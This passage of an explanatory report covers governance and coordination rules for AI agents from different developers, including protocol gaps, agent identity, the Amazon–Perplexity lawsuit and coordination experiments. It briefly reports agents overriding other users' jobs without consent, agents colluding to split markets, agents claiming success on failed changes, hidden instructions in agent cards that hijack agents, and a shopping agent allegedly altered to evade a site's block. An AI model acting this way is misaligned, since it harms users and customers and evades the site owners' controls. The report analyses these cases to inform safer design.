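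A2A has some rules of conduct for the exchange itself, including rules for authorisation requests, which Ghumare (2026) explains in the guide's second part. If the wholesaler's agent asks for approval, the restaurant's agent may give it, refuse, negotiate, or pass the request to whoever it works for. Agents should send credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read any credentials included in the messages. The wholesaler's agent must not treat the request itself as permission to proceed. These rules make the exchange safer, but they don't settle which party should give way when the two want different things.

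### What five protocols leave out

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) compares the specifications of five protocols with six requirements for self-governing groups of agents. The requirements come from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards. The protocols are MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

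They rated a requirement as supported if the specification defined everything the requirement called for, partial if it defined only some, and absent if it defined none. They counted only what the specification itself contained, not what a developer could build on top of it.

| Requirement | What a protocol would have to define | Protocols rated partial |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How participants join, leave and receive roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
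| Deliberation | How participants argue and challenge each other in turn | ACP |
| Voting | How a group combines its members' preferences | None |
| Dissent | How the record keeps minority views | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log from which to reconstruct a decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully supported any requirement. Of the 30 ratings, 24 were absent and six were partial.

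Some of the ratings are debatable. Kang and Diponegoro rated human escalation as absent from A2A, although an agent can pause a task to wait for a person's approval. The specification doesn't define which decisions need approval, so A2A doesn't fully meet the requirement, but "partial" would seem fair by the study's criteria. Kang and Diponegoro also treat ACP as a separate protocol, though it had merged into A2A in August 2025. They acknowledge that the partial ratings involved judgement and that protocols change quickly.

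Several of these gaps hardly matter between strangers. Kang and Diponegoro have in mind groups such as five agents in one company that must decide together whether a system meets compliance rules. A restaurant and a wholesaler have nothing to vote on, but they do need a record that both can trust. Without one, each firm would have only its own log if the leeks never arrived. The two firms also need to know when a dispute should go to a person, and whom to contact.

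The six requirements also leave out much of what ships' crews rely on. A protocol could meet them all without specifying which of two agents gives way, or what one should do if the other stops responding. Developers could add such rules through A2A's extensions, which allow new data, requirements and states. As of June, the study had found no governance extensions, but it estimated that the gap could narrow considerably within 6 to 12 months.

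### The cost of adding security late

Extensions are easier to add while few agents depend on the old version. Bucknall and colleagues (October 2026) support this with the history of the internet, whose first users were a small group of academics who mostly trusted one another. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017. Certificates were expensive and hard to install, and sites without them faced few direct consequences. HTTPS spread after free certificates became available, browsers began warning users about insecure sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites.

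MCP is growing much faster than the early internet did. One count found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Bucknall and colleagues also report more than 170,000 tools. These figures measure what is available, not how many agents use each tool.

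Some changes to MCP are already difficult. Its original method for registering agents with a server was hard to implement, and researchers found flaws in 96.6% of the servers they tested. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work. In April 2026, the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes commands from a configuration file to the operating system without checking them. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed on the assumption that the file is trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have prevented every existing server launched this way from starting until its developer updated it.

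Bucknall and colleagues claim to have shown only that the conditions for a serious security deficit in MCP exist, not that one has already built up. A2A's recent history is somewhat more encouraging. Version 1.0 changed the message format enough to break software written for the previous version, but developers have been moving over with the help of compatibility modes. A rule about who gives way would be harder to introduce gradually, because it could do harm if only half of an agent's partners follow it, whereas a new message format benefits an agent even if only some of its partners adopt it.

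### Who controls the protocols

Governments negotiated the collision regulations through a treaty, whereas private companies wrote the main agent protocols, and a few of those companies still control how the protocols develop. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but two lead maintainers, who hold the role for life, keep the final say over it. Six core maintainers make most of the technical decisions.

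The foundation's top membership tier is limited to eight companies, and the same eight have filled it from the start: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board. The next tier shares one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. Only the eight top-tier companies have seats on the technical committee. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

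Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols. Anyone can take part, and a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints many of its leaders. Participants can also petition to remove a leader. In practice, large companies pay many of the people who do the work, and between 2010 and 2019 the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts.

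Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control has advantages when a protocol is changing quickly, and that a small group could impose better security. They do not accuse the maintainers of abusing their position, but they worry that the maintainers could favour their employers' products or block a useful feature without having to answer to anyone else. The concern would be greater for a rule of conduct than for a message format, because a rule of conduct determines who bears a burden. For example, Amazon's cloud division is one of the eight companies with a seat on the board, while Amazon's online shop is in dispute with Perplexity and Meta, which have no seats, over whether their shopping agents may use it.

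### A file that asks visitors to stay out

Websites dealt with automated visitors long before AI agents began shopping online. Since the 1990s, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, to leave certain pages alone. Owners can set different rules for named crawlers, so a newspaper might allow a search engine's crawler but ask one that gathers text for training AI models to stay away. The IETF made the format an official standard in 2022.

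Compliance with the file is voluntary, and a crawler reads it only if its operator has programmed it to. For search engines, this works much like one of Lewis's conventions. They want sites to keep admitting them, and most sites want to appear in search results, so both do better if the crawler respects the file. A company that wants pages the owner will not give it has no such reason to comply. Its crawler can ignore the file or use another crawler's name, because the sender of a web request chooses the name it gives.

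This arrangement does not suit shopping agents well. If a person asks an agent to open one product page, the agent's developer can argue that the agent is acting as a browser, so rules for crawlers do not apply.

### Signing a request

A cryptographic signature makes a name much harder to fake. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who copies the agent's name cannot produce the signature without the private key, and a copied request will not work at another site or after it expires.

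The IETF published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. The following year it set up a working group to adapt the method for bots and agents.

A2A's agent cards can carry signatures too. Without one, an attacker could copy a well-known wholesaler's card, change only the address, and receive the restaurant's orders. An attacker could also hide instructions in the card's skill descriptions, which the restaurant's agent would feed to its own language model. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. But the attacker could sign the altered card with their own key, so the restaurant's agent has to know which key belongs to the real wholesaler. Ghumare stresses that even with a valid signature, a client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

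### Amazon and the shopper that did not announce itself

Signatures help only if an agent's developer wants the agent recognised. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

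According to Amazon's complaint, the company told Perplexity before suing that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get around it.

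Before suing, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep Comet out of its store. Perplexity called this bullying and a threat to users' freedom to choose their own assistants. After Amazon sued, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also compared Comet's assistant to the Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

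On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. An appeals court suspended the order the following week and overturned it on 4 August. The federal law on computer fraud applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the appeals judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They reached the same result under a similar California law.

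The court therefore did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the ruling was narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asks how this affects Perplexity's users. If the terms require an agent to identify itself and it doesn't, the customer may have broken the contract, perhaps without knowing what the agent disclosed.

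Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners were best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. One of Amazon's objections was that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

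But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. A developer who expects its agent to be blocked has little reason to identify it, because an agent that identifies itself and is turned away does worse than one that stays quiet. Ships do not face this choice, because they do not lose the right to be at sea by showing the correct lights. The dispute is more like the one over American surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, where China objects to the Americans' presence and not just to how they behave. Amazon makes the same objection when it compares agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if sites published terms on which they would admit some agents that did so.

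### Government work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage trusted adoption of agents and "cement" American dominance in the technology. By October, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative had supported a concept paper on how software and AI agents prove their identity and obtain authorisation, and a request for comments on agent security. Neither of these early documents sets a standard that a developer could follow. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, and a Chinese government research academy have also started work on standards for agents.

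Bucknall and colleagues think that NIST is right to work with the industry's own protocols. In the 1980s, international committees backed by governments and large manufacturers spent years designing a complete replacement for the internet's protocols. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were using the internet's protocols to discuss their work by email.

### What an identity proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key sent a message. If the recipient also knows which company holds the key, it can bill, warn or sue that company, though the company may be the wrong party. A request signed by Perplexity would identify the company that built the assistant, but the appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. To be useful in a dispute, an agent's identity would have to include its principal as well as its developer, or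 at least let a court find the principal afterwards.

An agent's identity reveals much less about what it will do. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions before its publisher added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. A signature on each version would have confirmed who published it without revealing the change. An agent's behavior can also change without its developer intending harm, because developers often replace the model that runs it, and instructions hidden in a web page can divert it from its task. Similarly, a ship's AIS broadcast gives the ship's name but not whether its crew will turn.

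An agent's name is more useful when it comes with a record of past conduct. ERC-8004 lets those who have dealt with an agent post feedback about it on a blockchain, where the results of independent checks can also be posted. A wholesaler's agent with a thousand satisfied customers is probably a safer partner than one with none. But a patient attacker can exploit such a record, as in the Postmark case, and an agent with a bad record may be able to register again under a new name. Strangers can rely more on a name if misbehaviour would make its owner lose something valuable, such as a deposit, a licence or years of good reviews.

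## Experiments in which AI agents meet unfamiliar partners

Researchers have paired AI agents with unfamiliar partners to find out how they act without an agreed rule. Most studies used copies of one model, which have far more in common than strangers do, but a few in 2026 mixed models from different developers.

### Private habits in a card game

Before language models, researchers often trained game-playing agents through self-play, in which a program controls both players and improves both over many games. In a cooperative game, this produces agents that work very well with their training partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) showed in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that these agents can do badly with other partners.

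These experiments used Hanabi, a card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The players build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Partners do better if they also agree on what a hint implies, for instance that the partner should play the identified card.

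Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same training method. Each pair had invented its own signals. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-play trains agents not to depend on such signals. Suppose you and a stranger must each pick one of ten levers without talking, and you score only if you pick the same one. A match scores 1 point on any of nine identical levers and 0.9 on the tenth. If you both choose at random among the nine, you average 0.11 points. The tenth is a better choice because it is the only lever you can both single out. Self-play agents scored the full point with their training partners but failed with unfamiliar ones. Other-play agents settled on the tenth lever and scored 0.9 with both training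 partners and new ones.

The method randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. In Hanabi these are the colours, so an agent can't learn that a hint about blue means "discard".

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
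| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Agents trained with other-play can still develop private signals. One used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes other-play as the previous best method for playing with new partners. It reports that its own agents tend to hint at a card's number to mean "play this". Unlike colours, numbers have an order that both players can see.

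The agents in these tests were strangers only in a limited sense, because the same team had trained them all in the same way. The players shared one score, so the problem was purely one of coordination. Hu and colleagues also assumed that independent designers could agree on a training method, even if they could not agree on moves.

### Models from different developers

A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and reason about its partner without training on that game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough for models to coordinate in nine small cooperative games. In some of the games, the paired models came from different developers.

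In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, but the game has no rule for whether "on" means cat or dog. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, so removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5. If Bob is going to guess, relying on the light is better only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it her way.

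Many models used the light anyway. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that the choice of meaning was arbitrary but still chose "on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on". Mixed pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not reliably solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with its copy because it always chose the same meaning. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical model. It began turning on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

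More capable models were not consistently better either. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy that several much larger ones missed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

These models often noticed different analogies, whereas Lewis thought that people mostly notice the same ones. In another game, they could match by choosing either the lever with the highest payoff, 1.01, or the one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Some models matched signals to animals in alphabetical order, which fails if one agent reads the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

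### Giving strangers the same principle

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short instruction to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary signal or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, agents from different developers consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. In tests with copies of the same model, it reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when models had to write their whole strategy as code in advance.

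This is good evidence that independent developers could make their agents more compatible by agreeing on a paragraph. The paragraph works rather like the rule for ships in fog, under which neither crew relies on the other and both may lose time. The agents similarly gave up points, earning 5 by removing the wall when they could have earned 10 with an agreed meaning for the light. In games where partners could have developed a signal over several turns, the principle kept them choosing the safe option.

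The agents in each mixed pair were almost strangers, since they came from different developers and had not agreed on signals beforehand. But they had identical interests and could not discuss what a signal meant before using it.

Being able to talk does not ensure that agents work well together. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the information needed to solve a puzzle. A single model could usually solve the puzzles when it had all the information. They tested 11 models from seven providers, mostly pairing each model with a copy of itself. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half compared with working alone. Agents invented facts that neither had been given, did not ask for information they lacked, failed to combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at those four failures recovered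 about 38% of the loss.

Sun and colleagues also tried three mixed pairs, each including the weak model GPT-4.1 nano. Here too the agents shared a goal. Two copies of nano averaged 0.35 out of 1 and two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, while one of each averaged 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which took which role. The other two mixed pairs combined models from different developers and did no worse than this pair from a single developer, but three pairs are too few to show whether having the same developer matters.

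### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents that meet repeatedly might not need a written rule. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. Each step paired two random agents from a population of 24, and each agent chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

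Each agent could see its own last five encounters, including its partners' choices. The list appeared in a new random order each time, and the agent's instructions did not mention a wider population. The researchers ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of copies of a single model.

With all four models, the whole population came to use one letter. Three of the models reached agreement by the 15th round, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. No agent was in charge, and none had a reason to seek agreement across the group. An agent that matched its partner nearly always repeated its choice, and one that didn't match usually switched to its partner's letter, so an early lead for one letter tended to grow.

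The populations favored some letters over others, although any letter would have worked equally well. In a version with only Q and M, individual agents with no history picked the two about equally often, but all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 populations, 36 of 40 Llama 2 populations and 26 of 40 Claude populations.

The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M and failed, then played Q and failed, returned to M 85% of the time, but an agent that failed with Q first and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time without a history would not reveal this.

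### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues next took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population switched to that letter.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
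| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The thresholds for models are rough because they come from only ten runs each, or three for Llama 3. All four models are also now old. But the results show that a convention's stability can depend heavily on which model the agents run and which option they have settled on.

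### Whether to wait for a convention

Later work confirms that language models can form conventions, though not always quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with a classical simulation that needed a median of 2,076 interactions to reach agreement. The fastest model reached agreement 28 times sooner, after about 74 interactions. The slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, took about half as many interactions as the simulation and failed to reach agreement in one of three runs.

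Groups of different models can also settle on shared names. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models coin new Korean words, put four different models in one community, and shared names formed in 97% of sessions. This was a low standard, since a name counted as shared if two agents used it. Two of the four models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of the 31 shared names. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better on two matching tasks, which suggests that coordination would be harder between unfamiliar partners.

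Waiting for a convention to emerge seems reasonable for vocabulary and other matters where a mismatch does little harm. It is a poor plan when one failure does serious harm, because agents in the naming game learned largely by failing. They also needed a memory of past encounters, which most agent systems do not keep. The convention that emerged could reflect a quirk of the most common model, and a company running a modest share of the agents might be able to replace it with one that suited its own products.

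A written rule avoids the learning period. Agents instructed to follow it regardless of what their recent partners did would also be harder to sway, since they would behave like the committed agents in the experiment. But they would be just as slow to abandon a bad rule.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the naming game, everyone gains from agreeing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied mixed-motive situations, in which users share a limited resource and each wants something different from it. The study compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used four settings and 77 scenarios, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. It tested up to five models in each setting: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max.

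These are the results for Opus 5, with team members able to exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Testing machines before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
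| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, teams failed almost completely in this setting and in the computing budget setting. In the clinic setting, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them.

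The failures differed by setting. In the computing task, more agents did nothing as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the personal assistant task, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order.

The models also differed in how often they interfered with other users' work. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it. Paliskara and colleagues report results model by model, so their results are weak evidence of how unfamiliar agents from different developers would treat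 each other. If a GPT agent and an Opus agent shared a budget, the Opus agent's user would probably lose out.

Specific rules recovered much of the lost performance. Clinic agents did better when told to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the single agent. In the software task, a team that had a lead, knew the priority order and was told to drop the last change reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

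In the personal assistant task, the researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns with no changes. Letting only a designated lead place the order made almost no difference. Written rules against overriding others helped, but teams still did much worse than the single agent. For agents that are strangers to each other, the priority order and the check are the most promising of these fixes, because neither requires rival companies to hand all their users' requests to one agent.

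### Giving identical agents different roles

A priority order works because it gives different agents different things to do. Without one, copies of the same model may all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running the same model shared capacity for eight jobs. The researchers gave the agents no numbers, gave them all the same number, or gave each a different number.

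Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs when agents had no number, 5.12 when they had the same number and 7.25 when they had different numbers. Groups using Gemini averaged 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25 in the same conditions. Haiku made the same choice in every condition, so the numbers did not help it. Although the agents were coordinating with copies of themselves rather than unfamiliar partners, the results support the crossing rule's approach of assigning different roles.

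### Shared goals without a responsible agent

Teams of AI agents can fail even when their members share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to one Claude agent and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running the same model. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

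Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave.

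Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished an assigned part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

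Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two measures together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable, since each measure alone worked better for some models than for others. A group chat added about 12 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to count as a clear improvement, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In the recommender task, combining the safety lead and the specification again worked best, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

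These teams were neither strangers nor rivals, and a manager could appoint the safety lead. When agents from two companies meet, a published rule could specify in advance which one is responsible, as the crossing rule does for ships. A rule that only required both agents to be careful might leave each waiting for the other to act.

### Bargaining and markets

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* includes a bargaining game, in which the parties' interests conflict more directly. It compares OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B with human players and specialised software from an earlier study. The model behaved cooperatively and did well both for itself and for the two players together. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model and does not show how that model would fare against another developer's agent instructed to hold out for a better price.

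Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm customers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which agents competing in a simulated market colluded to divide it between them without being told to. In the earlier example, two wholesalers' sales agents might learn not to compete for each other's customers. The agents would be predictable to each other, but the restaurant would pay more for leeks.

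Lee and colleagues argue that current experiments lack important features of a real society of agents. Many give the agents cooperative goals or very simple environments, and few combine independent aims with shared rules and a large population. They also suggest auditing agents as groups, because each agent may look harmless when tested alone. For example, an auditor who examined only one wholesaler's agent would see it decline some customers, which is suspicious only if the other wholesaler's agent declines all the rest.

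## Sea rules applied to one encounter between two AI agents

Giving agents different roles helped in several of these experiments, and ships already have rules that assign roles to strangers. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) argue in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that expecting agents to interact safely without rules is like expecting thousands of unregulated ships to organise their own shipping lanes. Both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact.

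Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz draw three lessons from the sea. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, so agents should have unique IDs, public registries and central incident reporting. The law of the sea obliges countries to cooperate, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty could be a starting point for similar duties. Ships also have ways to communicate and resolve conflicts, so agents need shared infrastructure to do the same. They acknowledge that the sea is the simpler case.

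These lessons mostly concern who the agents are and who oversees them, and they include no rule for which agent gives way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 lists five areas for action (identification, evaluation, monitoring, reporting and incentives), but none is such a rule. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, came closer in 2025 when it called for behavioural norms between agents, but it did not write them.

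### Two changes to one shipment

Suppose a record in a haulier's computer system assigns a shipment of leeks to the 5 a.m. van and a restaurant's north kitchen. Shortly after 2 a.m. the north kitchen's cold store fails, and the restaurant's agent sets out to redirect the leeks to the south kitchen. The wholesaler's agent, built by a different developer, sets out to move them to the 4 a.m. van to clear a loading bay. The 4 a.m. van does not go to the south kitchen.

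Either change would work alone. If both are made, the leeks travel on a van that never reaches their destination, and each agent reports success.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind on a live computing cluster. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software while another copied a service for a test release. The second agent copied the faulty version before the first had repaired it, and the first missed the copy because it had listed its repairs before the copy existed. Within about eight seconds, a faulty copy was waiting to receive live traffic. Across ten tasks with conflicts, uncoordinated agents succeeded in 13% of trials. In a simpler test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same item and only the last write was kept. They silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

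As in the crossing game, each agent in the shipment example would rather the other gave way. Suppose staying on the 5 a.m. van would cost the wholesaler $80, and accepting delivery to the north kitchen would cost the restaurant $30, because it would have to carry the leeks across town. A lost shipment would cost each of them far more.

### Rules for the encounter

The table adapts the sea rules to this encounter. "Inferred" marks a rule that follows from the comparison with ships but is not supported by any agent protocol or published proposal.

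| Rule for the agents | Sea rule behind it | What replaces the ships' geometry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show identity and authority | Lights and shapes | A signed identity and a registered statement of authority | Identity exists in A2A; authority proposed |
| Look for a conflict | Rules 5 and 7: look-out, risk of collision | The record's version number and a list of declared changes | Version checks exist inside single systems; shared list inferred |
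| Let the earlier declaration stand | Rule 15: crossing | The haulier's timestamp | Fixed order exists inside single systems; inferred for strangers |
| Give way early and visibly | Rules 8 and 16 | A posted withdrawal with a new plan | Inferred |
| Keep to the declared plan | Rule 17, first stage | The posted text of the change | Inferred |
| Act if the other agent fails | Rule 17, later stages | Deadlines on the haulier's clock | Inferred |
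| Make no feigned threats and impersonate nobody | INCSEA's ban on mock attacks; the ban on misusing distress signals | The sender's signature, and its authority over what it asserts | Message checks proposed |
| Use a few fixed signals, including "stop" | Rule 34 | Codes with one meaning each | Task states exist in A2A; "stop" between strangers inferred |
| Keep a log, notify both principals, hold reviews | INCSEA's complaints and annual meetings | Signed copies of the log | Log proposed; notice and joint review inferred |

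### Before either agent changes the record

Just as a ship shows lights, an agent needs to show whom it acts for and what it may change. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier that works like a licence plate. It means little to a stranger, but a registry can trace it to a legally responsible person or company. The agent's registry profile states what it may do and who authorised it. The haulier could confirm that the restaurant's agent may redirect this shipment, and would not need to see the rest of the restaurant's business.

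Each agent then posts a declaration at least two minutes before it changes anything. The declaration gives the version of the record the agent read, the change it intends to make and when. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a similar check for coding agents. Every file has a version number, and the system rejects a write based on an old version and shows the agent what has changed.

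The agents can treat any two open declarations on one record as a conflict until they establish otherwise, as a crew in doubt does with collision risk under Rule 7. Checking each field separately would miss the conflict between the restaurant and the wholesaler, because they want to change different fields. A false alarm would delay a delivery change by a minute or two.

### Which agent gives way

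The haulier's clock stamps the restaurant's declaration at 2:10:07 and the wholesaler's at 2:10:09. The earlier declaration stands, so the wholesaler's agent gives way. Both agents can read the timestamps but cannot alter them.

Lyu and colleagues' system also fixes an order in advance. When one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies the second agent, which repairs only the affected part of its plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and came within 5% of the same correctness. Locking the shared data saved almost no time, because agents held the locks while they reasoned and often blocked each other. But notifying agents works only if they correctly judge whether a change affects them. A budget model got this wrong in 5% of trials, and an unfamiliar agent might have a reason to get it wrong deliberately.

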